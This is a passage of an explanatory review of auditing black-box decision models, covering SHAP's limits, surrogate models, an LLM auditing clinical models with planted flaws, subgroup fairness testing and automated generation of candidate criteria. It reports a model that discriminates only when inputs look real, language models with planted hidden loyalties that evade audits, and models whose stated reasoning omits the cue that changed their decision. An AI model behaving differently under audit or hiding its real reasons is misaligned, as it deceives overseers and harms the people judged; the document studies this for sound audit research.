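|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 40 | 50 | 60 | 50 | 0 |
| Falling | 60 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 0 |
| Flat | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

The SHAP value is zero for all three models, although a sixth year of experience would raise the score in one, lower it in another and leave it unchanged in the third. Changing a model's scores for people outside this range can also change the SHAP value to any other number. Suppose that half of all applicants have less than four or more than six years' experience, and that the model gives them an average score of 10 instead of 50. The overall average falls to 30, and the SHAP value becomes 20 for the rising, falling and flat models alike.

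Now take any rule that turns the attribution into an answer of "rising" or "falling". Its specificity is the lowest probability, over all the rising models, that it answers "rising". Its sensitivity is the lowest probability, over all the falling models, that it answers "falling". Since a rising and a falling model can have the same attribution, the rule can't treat them differently, and

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

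A perfect rule would score 1 on both measures. A coin toss scores 0.5 on both, which already reaches the limit.

The theorem requires a rule to work for every model in the class, including the worst case, and training may seldom produce models as awkward as the ones in the table. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested real networks. They trained ten on each of eight standard datasets and found the true answers by moving one input at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range. In almost all the experiments, SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing, both at identifying whether to raise or lower an input and at identifying whether the output was sensitive to it. Simpler methods that use only the model's response near the case sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images they were also no better than guessing.

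The theorem leaves direct queries standing. An auditor who wants to know whether the output changes when an input changes can change the input and look. Suppose a model's output can move by at most L for each unit of input, and the auditor wants to detect a change of at least ε within a distance δ. With n random queries, Bilodeau and colleagues show that a simple test never raises a false alarm and has a sensitivity of

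1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five queries are enough for a sensitivity of 92 per cent. The number of queries grows exponentially if several inputs can vary together. The researchers estimate that ten pixels that might contain a watermark would need roughly 20,000. That is still feasible for many models, but the auditor has to decide beforehand which inputs to vary and how large a change matters.

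**A small average SHAP value does not guarantee that a model ignores an input.** Researchers often average the size of an input's SHAP values over many cases and discard the input if the average is small. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) constructs models in which an input's SHAP value is zero for every real case, even though the output clearly depends on that input. This can happen because SHAP combines values from different people, including in combinations that never occur in the data, and the model's outputs for those combinations can cancel out the input's effect. The paper proves that an auditor can discard an input with a small average if the SHAP values are calculated on rows made by shuffling each column of the data separately.

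A dishonest developer could exploit the same weakness. *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) repeated an earlier demonstration with a model that decided on loans by gender when the application looked real and by a decoy input when it looked artificial. SHAP ranked the decoy first for all 100 applicants.

### Rankings that depend on the copy

SHAP's rankings can also change when a model is retrained. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, studied inputs that carry much the same information, such as a borrower's income and debt-to-income ratio. Retraining with another random seed can reverse the order in which SHAP ranks such a pair. They found this instability in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets. They also proved that, when inputs overlap like this, no ranking can reflect each model accurately, stay the same after retraining and put every input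 in order.

The proposed solution is to average the SHAP values of 25 or more retrained models and report a tie where the inputs are interchangeable. This suits a scientist studying the data, but an auditor has to examine the one model in use, which the average may not describe. If that model relies on income and a retrained version relies on the debt ratio, their SHAP values may differ and still be correct for each model.

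The choice of model matters more when the auditor can't query the audited system and has to apply SHAP to a surrogate. The news organisation The Markup did this to investigate how Amazon ranks products. It collected pairs of products that Amazon had placed first and second in a search, and trained a random forest to predict which came first. Rawal and colleagues repeated the analysis with that forest and four other surrogates, which were about equally accurate. The table shows how much weight each surrogate gave to some of its inputs, by its own internal measure.

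| Surrogate | Accuracy | Amazon brand | Reviews | Sold by Amazon | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, The Markup's settings | 69% | 0.853 | 0.055 | 0.052 | 0.010 |
| Random forest, default settings | 69% | 0.255 | 0.246 | 0.082 | 0.233 |
| Logistic regression | 71% | 0.650 | 0.042 | 0.177 | 0.027 |
| Logistic regression, L1 penalty | 72% | 1.000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Logistic regression, L2 penalty | 69% | 0.587 | 0.032 | 0.245 | 0.018 |

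SHAP ranked the Amazon brand first for all five surrogates, so The Markup's main finding held. The order of the other inputs changed with the surrogate, probably because accuracy gave little guidance on which of them mattered. A model that used only the brand (fourth row) predicted Amazon's choices as well as any of the others. In the default forest, even a column of random numbers got nearly as much weight as the brand.

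Rawal and colleagues propose a method that doesn't use a surrogate. It fits a curve for each input directly to the recorded decisions and hides a random selection of the inputs during training, so that each curve shows how much that input helps predict the decisions on its own. The method often ranked "sold by Amazon" second. Two of the logistic regressions also gave that input their second-largest weight, although Rawal and colleagues present it as something the surrogates had missed. Like a surrogate, the curves are a simple model of Amazon's outputs. They show which inputs predict a decision, and those may not be the inputs that would change it.

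### A language model as the auditor

Nobody has a full list of a real model's faults, so it is hard to measure how often any such description leads an auditor to one. Researchers can instead add a known defect, called a planted flaw, and check whether the audit finds it, as they have also done with language models that have hidden behaviours. Liu and Yang did this with models trained on data from real patients in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (November 2026).

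The data came from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients in 36 countries. The models received 25 facts recorded at enrolment, such as age, blood pressure and level of consciousness. They predicted either death within six months or a wider outcome, death or dependency at six months. Liu and Yang trained four kinds of model for each outcome: a logistic regression, a neural network, gradient-boosted trees, and an explainable boosting machine, which is an additive model much like the ones Tan and colleagues used. They kept these eight clean models and made three flawed copies of each, for a total of 32. Each of the 24 copies had one flaw, of one of three kinds:

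- The model underestimated the risk for a subgroup, such as women with one particular type of stroke.
- The model reversed the effect of a known risk factor, so that, for example, drowsy patients came out safer than alert ones.
- The predicted risk jumped or dropped at a point with no medical meaning, such as a blood pressure of 159.

Liu and Yang used log-odds to measure the flaws. Log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the predicted risk. Each subgroup flaw and each step shifted the log-odds by 1, which is enough to cut a risk of 40 per cent to about 20 per cent.

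GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, audited each of the 32 models three times. It could run calculations and request predictions for invented patients, but it had no access to weights, files or the internet. It had to return a surrogate, a list of problems and a list of unexpected relationships, in a form that a program could evaluate by rules fixed in advance. The prompt did not mention that flaws had been planted, but it listed the same three kinds as problems to report: subgroups with the wrong risk, effects in the wrong direction and abrupt steps.

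**The surrogates were accurate but long.** Their average R² was 0.976, compared with 0.959 for surrogates from a conventional statistical procedure. Their median length was 128 terms, compared with 42, so a doctor would struggle to take one in at a glance. The neural networks were the hardest to copy. In a separate trial on the two clean networks, access to the weights made almost no difference.

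GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs and listed it first in 68 of those. All three misses were on the same model, where the reversed risk factor had a smaller effect than in any other. The three runs on each model always agreed, so the effective sample size is 24 flawed models, and the 95 per cent interval for the success rate is 80 to 99 per cent.

A script that Liu and Yang wrote to detect the flaws found all 24. It searches for subgroups defined by up to three conditions, checks the direction of each established risk factor, and finds the largest jump in each partial dependence curve. The comparison favours the script because Liu and Yang knew which kinds of flaw to look for and gave it the list of risk factors. The language model had to supply that medical knowledge itself.

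GPT-6 Astra also made 1,132 reports of other problems. The program could check 1,089 of them, and 655 of those (60 per cent) failed. To pass, a reported step or subgroup effect had to be at least 0.25 in log-odds, and a reported reversal had to hold on average across patients. Liu and Yang then sorted the failures by what the model really did.

| Result of the check | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
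| Passed | 434 | 40% |
| Failed: present in the model, but smaller than 0.25 | 412 | 38% |
| Failed: true for at least 5 per cent of patients, but not on average | 79 | 7% |
| Failed: not found in the model | 164 | 15% |

Nearly all the effects below 0.25 were steps in the boosted trees and explainable boosting machines. These models build their predictions out of steps, so a careful search will find many. The median size was 0.15, enough to move a risk from 20 to about 22.5 per cent. Liu and Yang chose these categories after seeing the results and set no minimum size, so some of the steps were real but trivial.

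The lists were even longer for clean models, averaging 17.3 problems compared with 10.0 for flawed ones. GPT-6 Astra reported at least one problem in 21 of the 24 runs on clean models, and in 11 of those 21 the program could not find the first problem listed. Being listed first is therefore a much better sign that a problem exists when the model is known to have a flaw, which an auditor of a real system cannot assume. Still, every report makes a claim that a program can check with further queries.

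Few of the unexpected relationships were medical discoveries. GPT-6 Astra listed 601 in the clean models, and Liu and Yang tested them on patients who had joined the trial later. Only 68 (11 per cent) held, compared with 6 per cent of random pairs of inputs. A conventional statistical scan of the earlier patients found 101 relationships, of which 28 per cent held. When the researchers kept only the relationships that also held in the earlier patients, the rates were similar: 33 per cent for the language model and 30 per cent for the scan. An accurate description of a model includes whatever noise the model has learned. That noise still matters to an auditor, because a model that relies on a relationship absent from later patients is selecting on something it shouldn't.

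The result of 69 out of 72 comes from a search for three kinds of large flaw that the prompt had described. Liu and Yang acknowledge that their study does not show what a language model would find without being told what kind of flaw to look for, which is a harder task.

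## Why it is hard to know where to look

Outside an experiment, nobody can tell an auditor which kind of flaw a system has. The auditor has to name a candidate criterion, a property that might be changing decisions, before testing whether it does. Naming candidates is often harder than testing them, and a four-step argument explains why this limits what an audit can find:

1. An auditor can only test a stated hypothesis.
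2. The possible criteria vastly outnumber those that anyone can test.
3. Auditors take their candidates from the law, from past scandals and from the vocabulary they already have.
4. A hidden criterion may be missing from the records, lack a name, or affect decisions only in rare cases.

If these premises hold, an audit that finds nothing clears the system only of the criteria that the auditor tested.

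### An auditor tests a stated hypothesis

Cen and Alur, in *AI Auditing and the Access Question*, treat a black-box audit as a statistical test. The auditor turns a requirement into a function g, which gives each model f a number, and the model complies if g(f) ≤ 0. For example, if a regulator allows two groups' selection rates to differ by at most 5 percentage points, then

g(f) = |selection rate of group 1 − selection rate of group 2| − 0.05.

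The auditor submits cases, collects the outputs and chooses between the hypotheses that the model complies (g(f) ≤ 0) and that it doesn't (g(f) > 0). Since the evidence is limited, either choice could be wrong. The auditor sets a limit in advance on the risk of wrongly accusing a compliant model, often 5 per cent, and looks for the decision rule that detects the most violations within that limit.

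One hypothesis is the default and stands unless there is strong evidence against it, which Cen and Alur compare to a legal presumption. If the default is compliance, the auditor carries the burden of proof and the company has no incentive to hand over evidence. Swapping the hypotheses moves the burden to the company, but someone still has to write down g. A lender can try to prove that its model doesn't select on ethnicity, but it can't prove that the model has no hidden criteria until someone specifies what would count as a hidden criterion.

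An auditor could test one broad hypothesis, such as "nothing except income, debts and repayment history affects the decision", by holding those three inputs fixed, scrambling all the others and seeing whether any decision changed. This is a good test for a model with a few dozen separate inputs, and it can catch a criterion that the auditor never thought of. But an approved input can carry an unwanted criterion, just as savings carried information about an applicant's district in the loan example. The test also doesn't work for a résumé, because the same sentences convey the applicant's qualifications, writing style and background, and an auditor can't scramble the style and background without changing the qualifications too.

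Surrogates and response curves don't start from a hypothesis either, but they lead to a finding only when someone notices something odd in them and can say what it is. Researchers also expect automated auditors to say specifically what they have found. In *Distill to Detect* (2026), two such auditors questioned language models with planted preferences, such as one for Fanta. Both had instructions to look for some kind of preference, and the scoring program for one gave no credit for reporting only that the model seemed biased.

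### More candidates than anyone can test

Suppose a lender records thirty yes-or-no facts about each applicant, such as whether the person owns a car. Any combination of these facts defines a subgroup that the lender's model might treat differently.

| Conditions in the combination | Ways to choose the facts | Yes/no patterns for each choice | Subgroups |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 30 | 2 | 60 |
| Two | 435 | 4 | 1,740 |
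| Three | 4,060 | 8 | 32,480 |
| Up to three | | | 34,280 |

If a subgroup can have any number of conditions, it can require a yes, require a no or ignore the answer for each of the thirty yes-or-no facts. That makes 3³⁰ − 1 subgroups, or about 2 × 10¹⁴. Text offers even more possibilities. The 50,000 terms in Amazon's recruiting models form about 1.25 billion pairs, not counting longer phrases or style.

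The cost of testing a candidate depends on the power the auditor wants, which is the chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, point out that auditors have had little guidance on how much data this takes. For a paired test that uses McNemar's test, the number of pairs is roughly

n ≈ (z₁ + z₂)² × f / d².

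Here f is the share of pairs in which the decision flips, and d is the net effect on the selection rate. The value of z₁ depends on how strict the test is, and z₂ is 0.84 for a power of 80 per cent. If 10 per cent of pairs flip and the auditor wants to detect an effect of 2 percentage points, f/d² is 250. At the usual 5 per cent level z₁ is 1.96, so the test needs about 2,000 pairs.

An auditor who runs 50 independent tests on harmless candidates at the 5 per cent significance level has a 92 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. The Bonferroni correction keeps this chance to 5 per cent or less by dividing the significance level by the number of candidates. It is stricter than the Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

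| Candidates | Level for each test | z₁ | Pairs for each candidate | Pairs in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 1.96 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 50 | 0.001 | 3.29 | 4,300 | 215,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.00005 | 4.06 | 6,000 | 6 million |
| 34,280 | 0.0000015 | 4.82 | 8,000 | 274 million |

Testing a thousand candidate criteria instead of one only triples the number of pairs needed for each. Six million pairs would be impossible in a field experiment with human employers, but a company could run them through its own software and reuse the unaltered applications for every criterion. The bottleneck is thinking of the thousand criteria, and someone also has to work out how to edit an application for each.

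Cen and Alur note that the usual problems of multiple testing get worse when an auditor doesn't know in advance how many tests there will be, or chooses the next test based on earlier results.

Most of the 2 × 10¹⁴ subgroups are empty, so the search is less difficult than that figure suggests. The average subgroup has twenty conditions. If each fact is true of half the applicants, independently of the others, only about one applicant in a million meets all twenty. But ignoring empty subgroups hardly shortens the list of 34,280, since even a subgroup with three conditions contains one applicant in eight.

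Some groups are too small for an auditor to learn much from past decisions. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates how badly a system has to treat a small group before the disparity becomes statistically significant. If the system rejects 40 per cent of people overall, it would have to reject eight members of a group of ten. In the smallest groups, the disparity would not be significant even if the system rejected everyone.

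### Searching all the subgroups at once

An auditor can use the same record of past decisions to check all the subgroups together, and the data required grows with the number of attributes rather than the far larger number of subgroups. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) gives methods for bounding the disparities across a whole collection of subgroups and flagging the large disparities.

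The harder problem is finding the worst subgroup in a reasonable time. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, begin with a simple case. A population divides evenly into Black men, Black women, White men and White women, and a system selects all the Black men and White women and nobody else. It selects half of all men, half of all women, half of all Black people and half of all White people, so an audit of race and sex separately finds nothing. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering. To rule it out, they require that every subgroup g in a chosen class satisfies

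α(g) × β(g) ≤ γ.

α is the subgroup's share of the population, β is the difference between its selection rate and the overall rate, and γ is the tolerance. For Black women, α is 0.25 and β is 0.5, so the product is 0.125. Multiplying by α lets the auditor disregard tiny groups, whose rates are unreliable, but it can hide severe treatment of small groups. If a system selects half of all applicants but rejects every member of a group that makes up 1 per cent of them, the product is only 0.005.

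Kearns and colleagues proved that finding a subgroup that breaks this requirement is equivalent to agnostic learning, in which an algorithm looks for the rule that best predicts an outcome, without assuming that any available rule is perfect. In an audit, the outcome is the system's decision, and the rule may use only the protected attributes.

For example, suppose a system selects 500 of 1,000 applicants. Among the applicants are 200 women over fifty, of whom it selects 60. Their share of the population is 0.2 and their selection rate is 0.2 below the overall rate, so the product is 0.04. Now consider the rule "women over fifty are rejected and everyone else is selected". It is right about 140 of the women over fifty and 440 of the other applicants, which is 580 out of 1,000. Guessing "selected" for everyone would be right 500 times. Whenever a system selects exactly half of the applicants,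 a rule of this kind has an accuracy of

0.5 + 2 × α × β.

A subgroup with a large disparity gives a rule that beats guessing, and any such rule identifies a subgroup with a disparity, so an algorithm for finding either one can be used to find the other.

Agnostic learning is hard even for simple rules, such as a combination of yes-or-no conditions or a threshold on a weighted sum. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, any algorithm that solves every case has a running time that grows impractically fast with the number of attributes. The same limit applies to auditing, because a fast auditing algorithm that always worked would also be a fast learning algorithm that always worked. *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (2024) proves that auditing subgroups based on weighted sums remains hard even when the attributes follow the ordinary bell curve. The proof assumes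 that the learning with errors problem is hard, an assumption cryptographers also rely on.

These results concern the worst case. In practice, logistic regression and neural networks often find a good rule, though they are not guaranteed to find the best one. The equivalence holds for each dataset separately, so a method that can learn to predict a particular dataset's decisions can also find the disparities in it.

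Kearns and colleagues tried this on records of 1,994 American communities, with a model that predicted which ones had high rates of violent crime. A regression searched 18 attributes, most of them about race, for subgroups in which the model wrongly predicted high crime unusually often or rarely. Whenever the regression found a large enough disparity, the training procedure penalised it and adjusted the model. The most accurate models misclassified about 12 per cent of communities, and their worst disparity was 0.025 on a version of the α × β measure. Removing every disparity the regression could find raised the error rate to about 21 per cent, still lower than the 30 per cent from predicting low crime everywhere.

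Anyone can check a disparity that such a search finds by calculating the subgroup's rate, but the heuristic may miss other disparities. The search also covers only the recorded attributes that somebody has chosen to include. The auditor doesn't have to think of "women over fifty", but someone must already have recorded age and sex. The auditor also can't simply demand equal treatment of every conceivable subgroup because, as Kearns and colleagues point out, any imperfect model is unfair to the group of people it got wrong.

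### Where auditors get their candidates

Many candidate criteria come from the law. Local Law 144, for example, covers sex, race and ethnicity. Lawmakers have also decided which systems to examine, mostly in areas such as employment and education.

Auditors sometimes decide what to test for based on past scandals. After the reports about Amazon's recruiting tool, it made sense to check hiring software for a bias against women. But Gao and colleagues found that, while GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 percentage points, models from 2024 onwards either favoured women or had no gap. An auditor who looked only for a bias against women would have passed all the newer models, including those that favoured women.

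Auditors also need a word for a property before they can propose it. In *Improving fairness in machine learning systems* (Holstein et al., 2018), a technical director said that people looking for unfairness usually start with attributes such as ethnicity and gender, although for software that marks essays it might matter more whether the writer is a native speaker. More recently, *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) used an automated search and reported that language models' decisions depended on fluency and on how formal the writing was, neither of which is on the usual list of demographic attributes.

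*A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (Alexander, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked outside the usual places by using everyday activities from the American Time Use Survey. For each activity, GPT-5.4 wrote a situation with two reasonable options, such as giving a feverish child medicine or calling a nurse. The model then chose an option while playing invented people who differed by race, gender or political ideology, with twenty people in each group. The 804 combinations of activity and type of group yielded 506 cases in which the choices differed significantly between groups. These cases came from all 17 of the survey's activity categories, including shopping, recreation and dealing with government offices.

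The team was looking for differences and gave each combination up to four attempts without correcting for the repeats, so chance alone could have produced up to about 150 of the 506 cases. The model was also playing characters rather than judging applicants. Still, 506 is far more than chance would explain, and few auditors would have thought to check whether an AI agent's choice between texting a childcare provider and booking online depends on the user's race.

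One remedy is to ask more people which criteria to look for. *All Eyes on the Ranker* (2026) argues that audits with a wide range of participants, including people from marginalised groups, can uncover harms that technical benchmarks miss. This probably helps, since non-native speakers are more likely than native speakers to suspect that a model penalises non-native writing.

But participants have their own blind spots. Alexander and colleagues showed pairs of their cases to 500 American adults, who made 8,010 choices about which case more urgently needed a review. In one case, the model was more likely to sound an outdoor siren on meeting a stranger when it was playing a woman. One participant objected that this made women look too fearful, while another found it realistic. Participants often judged a difference by whether it seemed plausible, so a familiar stereotype could go unquestioned.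 These participants were ranking differences that the researchers had already found. Someone who has to propose candidates without such a list may never think to question a difference that seems normal.

Checklists help people remember known problems, but *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* (2026) recommends using them to prompt discussion and warns against treating them as complete.

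Companies also learn about problems from complaints. A software engineer told Holstein and colleagues that a team has to release its model and "then you'll know if there's fairness issues if someone raises hell online". In their 2018 survey, 51 per cent of respondents said it was very or extremely accurate that their teams often discovered serious problems only after release, despite user studies. Complaints work best when users can see the fault themselves, as with a wrongly labelled photograph. A rejected job applicant sees only one decision, and can't tell whether the same model rejected everyone else who wrote in short sentences.

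### Criteria that are unrecorded, unnamed or rare

Missing records limit any comparison of selection rates. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) notes that records are sometimes less complete for some groups than for others.

Paired tests avoid some of this problem because the auditor writes the property into the application and doesn't need to know which past applicants had it. An auditor could add a stammer to a recorded interview even if the company had never noted who stammers, but would first have to think of testing for it.

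Other properties have no ready name. *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2024) studied American judges' decisions about whom to jail before trial. By law, these decisions should depend on the defendant's risk. A neural network trained to predict the decisions from the defendant's mug shot alone accounted for between a quarter and nearly half of the predictable variation. The detention rate was 20.4 percentage points higher for the quarter of defendants with the highest predictions than for the quarter with the lowest. The difference between people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes was only 4.8 points.

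Age, sex, race, skin colour and the facial traits that psychologists had already studied explained only 22.3 per cent of the variation in the network's predictions of whom judges would detain. To find out what else mattered, the researchers showed people pairs of artificial faces that differed in their predicted chance of detention and asked them to describe the difference. Many described how well groomed the person looked. In a second round, with grooming held constant, they described how heavy the face was. Judges' actual detention rates were 5.5 percentage points lower for the most groomed quarter of defendants than for the least groomed, and 7 points lower for those with the heaviest faces than for those with the least heavy. Both patterns were new even to people working in a public defender's office and a legal aid society.

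Ludwig and Mullainathan found that participants who played the judge in an experiment jailed less-groomed defendants more often, but they don't claim to have shown that grooming itself changes judges' decisions. They also show that people can name such a property once they have suitable examples to compare. But an auditor starting from a list of protected groups would have tested race and skin colour and had no reason to test either of the new features.

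**A criterion may also apply too rarely for a test to find it.** Suppose an auditor submits 300 pairs and no decision flips. If the true flip rate were 1 per cent, the chance of seeing no flips would be

(1 − 0.01)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

If an auditor tests n pairs and finds no flips, they can rule out flip rates above about 3/n at the usual 95 per cent confidence, but not lower rates. With 300 pairs, that limit is about 1 per cent.

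Larger samples don't help much if the criterion depends on a rare circumstance. Suppose a model penalises career breaks only in applications from former soldiers, who make up one applicant in a thousand. A random sample of 2,000 pairs would contain about two of them. Even if the decision flipped for both, nobody would notice two extra flips among the 200 or so that occur anyway. An auditor who suspected the connection could test 2,000 former soldiers and find the penalty easily. Choosing which cases to submit is therefore part of specifying the criterion to test for, and Cen and Alur list it among the main difficulties of black-box auditing. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that audits of language models with a planted loyalty failed until the auditors knew whom it favoured, and seldom succeeded even then.

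A criterion that affects one in a thousand applications can still do much harm. It may do little at a single employer with a few hundred applicants, but the pymetrics records covered about 4.2 million applications, and the same rate there would affect 4,200. The harm would also fall on the same kind of person every time, at every employer that used the model.

### What a clean result clears

A system can show no bias on the properties auditors usually check and still select on others. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* (2024) describes a study of résumé screening that found no racial or gender bias in a version of ChatGPT but found that it discriminated by pregnancy status and political affiliation. A different study of the same version found extensive racial and gender bias, so the first study's result on race and gender may apply only to its particular test.

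The choice of test can matter as much as the choice of which criterion to test for. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites an experiment by Vohra and Ravikiran on hiring, lending and medical triage, in which the applications differed only in the name. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple tests. But switching between rating and ranking the applicants affected the model's results about as much as changing the names did.

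A high detection rate can cover only the inputs that the auditor thought to test. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) describes a tool that resets an applicant's protected attributes and their known proxies to the values of the most favoured group, then scores the application again. If the decision changes, those inputs made the difference. On census data, the size of the change in score identified the affected decisions with an AUC of 0.963. However, Barach counted a decision as affected only if resetting the listed inputs changed it, so this figure doesn't measure how well the tool finds bias that comes through other inputs. Barach acknowledges that the tool misses proxies that aren't on the list. Correcting the flagged decisions narrowed the gap between groups but didn't close it, because inputs that Barach had classed as merit still carried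 some information about the protected attributes.

Audits that look only at decisions can miss differences in how a model reaches them. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) gives the example of two loan applicants who differ only in their protected group. The model approves both, but it counts debt more heavily against one of them. The auditor sees two identical decisions, although the heavier weight could lead to a refusal for someone with slightly more debt.

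A clean audit can be reassuring about criteria nobody tested if the tested ones are a random sample, just as engineers can test a random sample of bolts from a factory and draw conclusions about the rest. If an auditor could draw 50 candidates at random from all the possible ones, and reliable tests cleared every one, it would be reasonable to conclude that at most about 6 per cent of the rest were selection criteria. With 34,280 candidates, that would still allow for about 2,000 selection criteria.

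Real auditors test the best-known properties rather than choosing at random, but developers also know about these properties and may already have dealt with them. For example, an audit of the terms that Amazon's engineers had neutralised would have found no problems, but it wouldn't have shown whether the models used any of the thousands of other terms available to them.

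## Generating candidate criteria automatically

Researchers have begun to automate proposing candidate criteria as well as testing them. If the audited system is a language model, the easiest source of candidates is the reasoning that many such models write out before they decide. An auditor could collect every stated reason and test each one, but the written reasoning can omit the factor that changed the decision.

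### Why the stated reasons are not enough

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a 2023 study in which Turpin and colleagues put cues into prompts, for instance by attributing an answer to an expert. The cues shifted the models' answers, but the models' explanations never mentioned them.

Young ran a similar experiment on twelve newer open-weight models. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and with each of six kinds of hint. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model acknowledged the hint in 39.7 to 89.9 per cent of cases, depending on the model. An earlier study had found rates of 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. All these figures are approximate, since three ways of judging the same cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

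The auditor's findings also depend on which text they read. Reasoning models produce a long working text and then a shorter answer for the user. In a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of the working texts but only 28.6 per cent of the answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that the two texts diverged in 19.6 per cent of cases for one model and 94.7 per cent for another.

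Karvonen and Marks had already seen this in Claude Sonnet 4's hiring decisions, and it also happens with loans. In one test, the model assessed two copies of a loan request from a janitor with a stated income of $156,564, and gave financial reasons for both decisions. It rejected the copy that described the applicant as Caucasian, calling the income a possible sign of fraud, and approved the copy that described the applicant as African American, calling the income strong.

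*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) calls reasoning complete if it captures everything in the prompt that bears on the answer. An auditor who wants a full list of candidate criteria needs complete reasoning, and the paper's experiments show that models often don't provide it.

A system's stated reasons can still suggest candidate criteria. For *Self-Interpretability* (2025), researchers trained GPT-4o to give particular weights to the attributes of options when choosing between them, then asked what weights it was using. Its reports had a correlation of 0.54 with the weights that guided its decisions, compared with 0.10 for reports from the same model without the training. But even the higher correlation accounts for only about 29 per cent of the variation in the actual weights.

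### From thirty cases to a list of tests

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues describe a program that names candidates without relying on the audited model's reasons. It uses several language models and needs only black-box access to the audited one. The procedure has seven steps:

1. Sort the résumés or applications into ten groups of similar cases, and take three from each group.
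2. Show these 30 cases to a language model, OpenAI's o3, and ask which properties might sway a biased person. For each property, o3 also writes instructions for adding it to an application and for removing it.
3. Have a second model write two versions of each case, one with the property and one without.
4. Have a third model rate up to 100 of these pairs from 1 to 5 for how cleanly they isolate the property. Discard the property unless at least 75 per cent of the pairs score 4 or 5.
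5. Run the audited model on the unaltered cases, and discard any property that it cites as a reason in more than 30 per cent of its answers.
6. Submit the pairs to the audited model in stages, starting with about 200 and doubling the number each time. Apply McNemar's test at every stage.
7. Look at the pairs in which the decision flipped, and discard the property if the model cites it in more than 30 per cent of those answers.

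The proposer has access only to the applications, not to the audited model's decisions, so it has to guess what might matter. By contrast, Liu and Yang's auditor could query the model it was describing.

Testing in stages saves money, but checking the results repeatedly gives luck more chances to produce a false alarm. The program therefore sets a stricter limit on the p-value early on:

limit at this stage = 2 × (1 − Φ(z / √t)).

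Here t is the share of the available cases used so far, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and z is the value that corresponds to the final limit. With a Bonferroni correction for 50 candidates, z is 3.29 and the limit halfway through the cases is about 1 in 300,000, so only a very clear effect can end the test early. The program also drops a candidate once it has less than a 1 per cent chance of reaching significance. The two rules cut the cost by about a third, to $5,043 for the whole study, or $97 per reported effect.

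### What the program found

The team tested seven models released in 2025, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The hiring task used the résumés from Karvonen and Marks's study, and the loan and admissions tasks used synthetic applications.

| Task | Cases available | Models favouring women | Models favouring Black or other minority applicants | New criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
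| Hiring | 1,336 | 5 | 5 | Spanish ability (1 model, 4.0 points) |
| Loans | 2,500 | 5 | 2 | English proficiency (3 models, 2.1 to 4.8 points); formal tone (2 models, 3.3 to 4.4 points) |
| Admissions | 1,500 | 3 | 4 | None |

The program reported 52 effects, with different ways of testing the same property counted separately. They averaged 3.4 percentage points and ranged from 1.5 to 6.0. Every effect of sex favoured women, and every effect of race or ethnicity favoured minority applicants.

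Karvonen and Marks had already found the effects of sex and race in hiring by hand, so recovering them shows that the program works on known cases. It is weaker evidence that o3 can think of unexpected criteria, because o3's instructions told it to pay special attention to protected attributes. The findings on language ability and tone are better evidence of that ability, because the instructions didn't mention either.

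The Spanish result remains unclear because a model might value a second language or might associate Spanish with Hispanic applicants. The team tested Spanish, French, German and Mandarin on four models, with 200 pairs for each combination. Adding Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5.0 points. French and German had effects between −2.5 and 2.0 points, and Mandarin had a large effect on only one model. This suggests that the models respond to more than language skill. But none of the results remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and the four models did not include QwQ-32B, which had produced the original finding.

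### What the program discards or never tests

The quality check removed 235 of the 556 candidate criteria (42 per cent), and 65 per cent of those for hiring. It rejected age because the program made applicants seem older by adding jobs going back twenty years, which also made them more experienced. It rejected the prestige of the applicant's school because the edits replaced a Harvard bachelor's degree with a lower qualification from a community college. The check was right to reject these pairs, but this left the audited models untested for age. An auditor would have to write better pairs by hand.

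Some flawed pairs got through. One résumé edited to add fluent Spanish also gained experience translating documents. In a pair meant to vary only the tone of a loan request, the casual version asked for money for "a nice vacation", while the formal version called the vacation "much-needed" and said it was for the applicant's family. A lender might reasonably care about that difference, so the apparent effect of formal tone may be partly due to the change in content.

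The program also excludes large effects if the model cites them in its explanations. Living near the job raised acceptance by 20.0 points in one test, and good English raised it by 21.5 points in a follow-up test on hiring, but the program reported neither because the models had cited both. This rule makes sense for a study of unstated reasons, but in an audit of hidden criteria it discards useful evidence, since a developer who hasn't read thousands of explanations may not know that the model favors people who live nearby.

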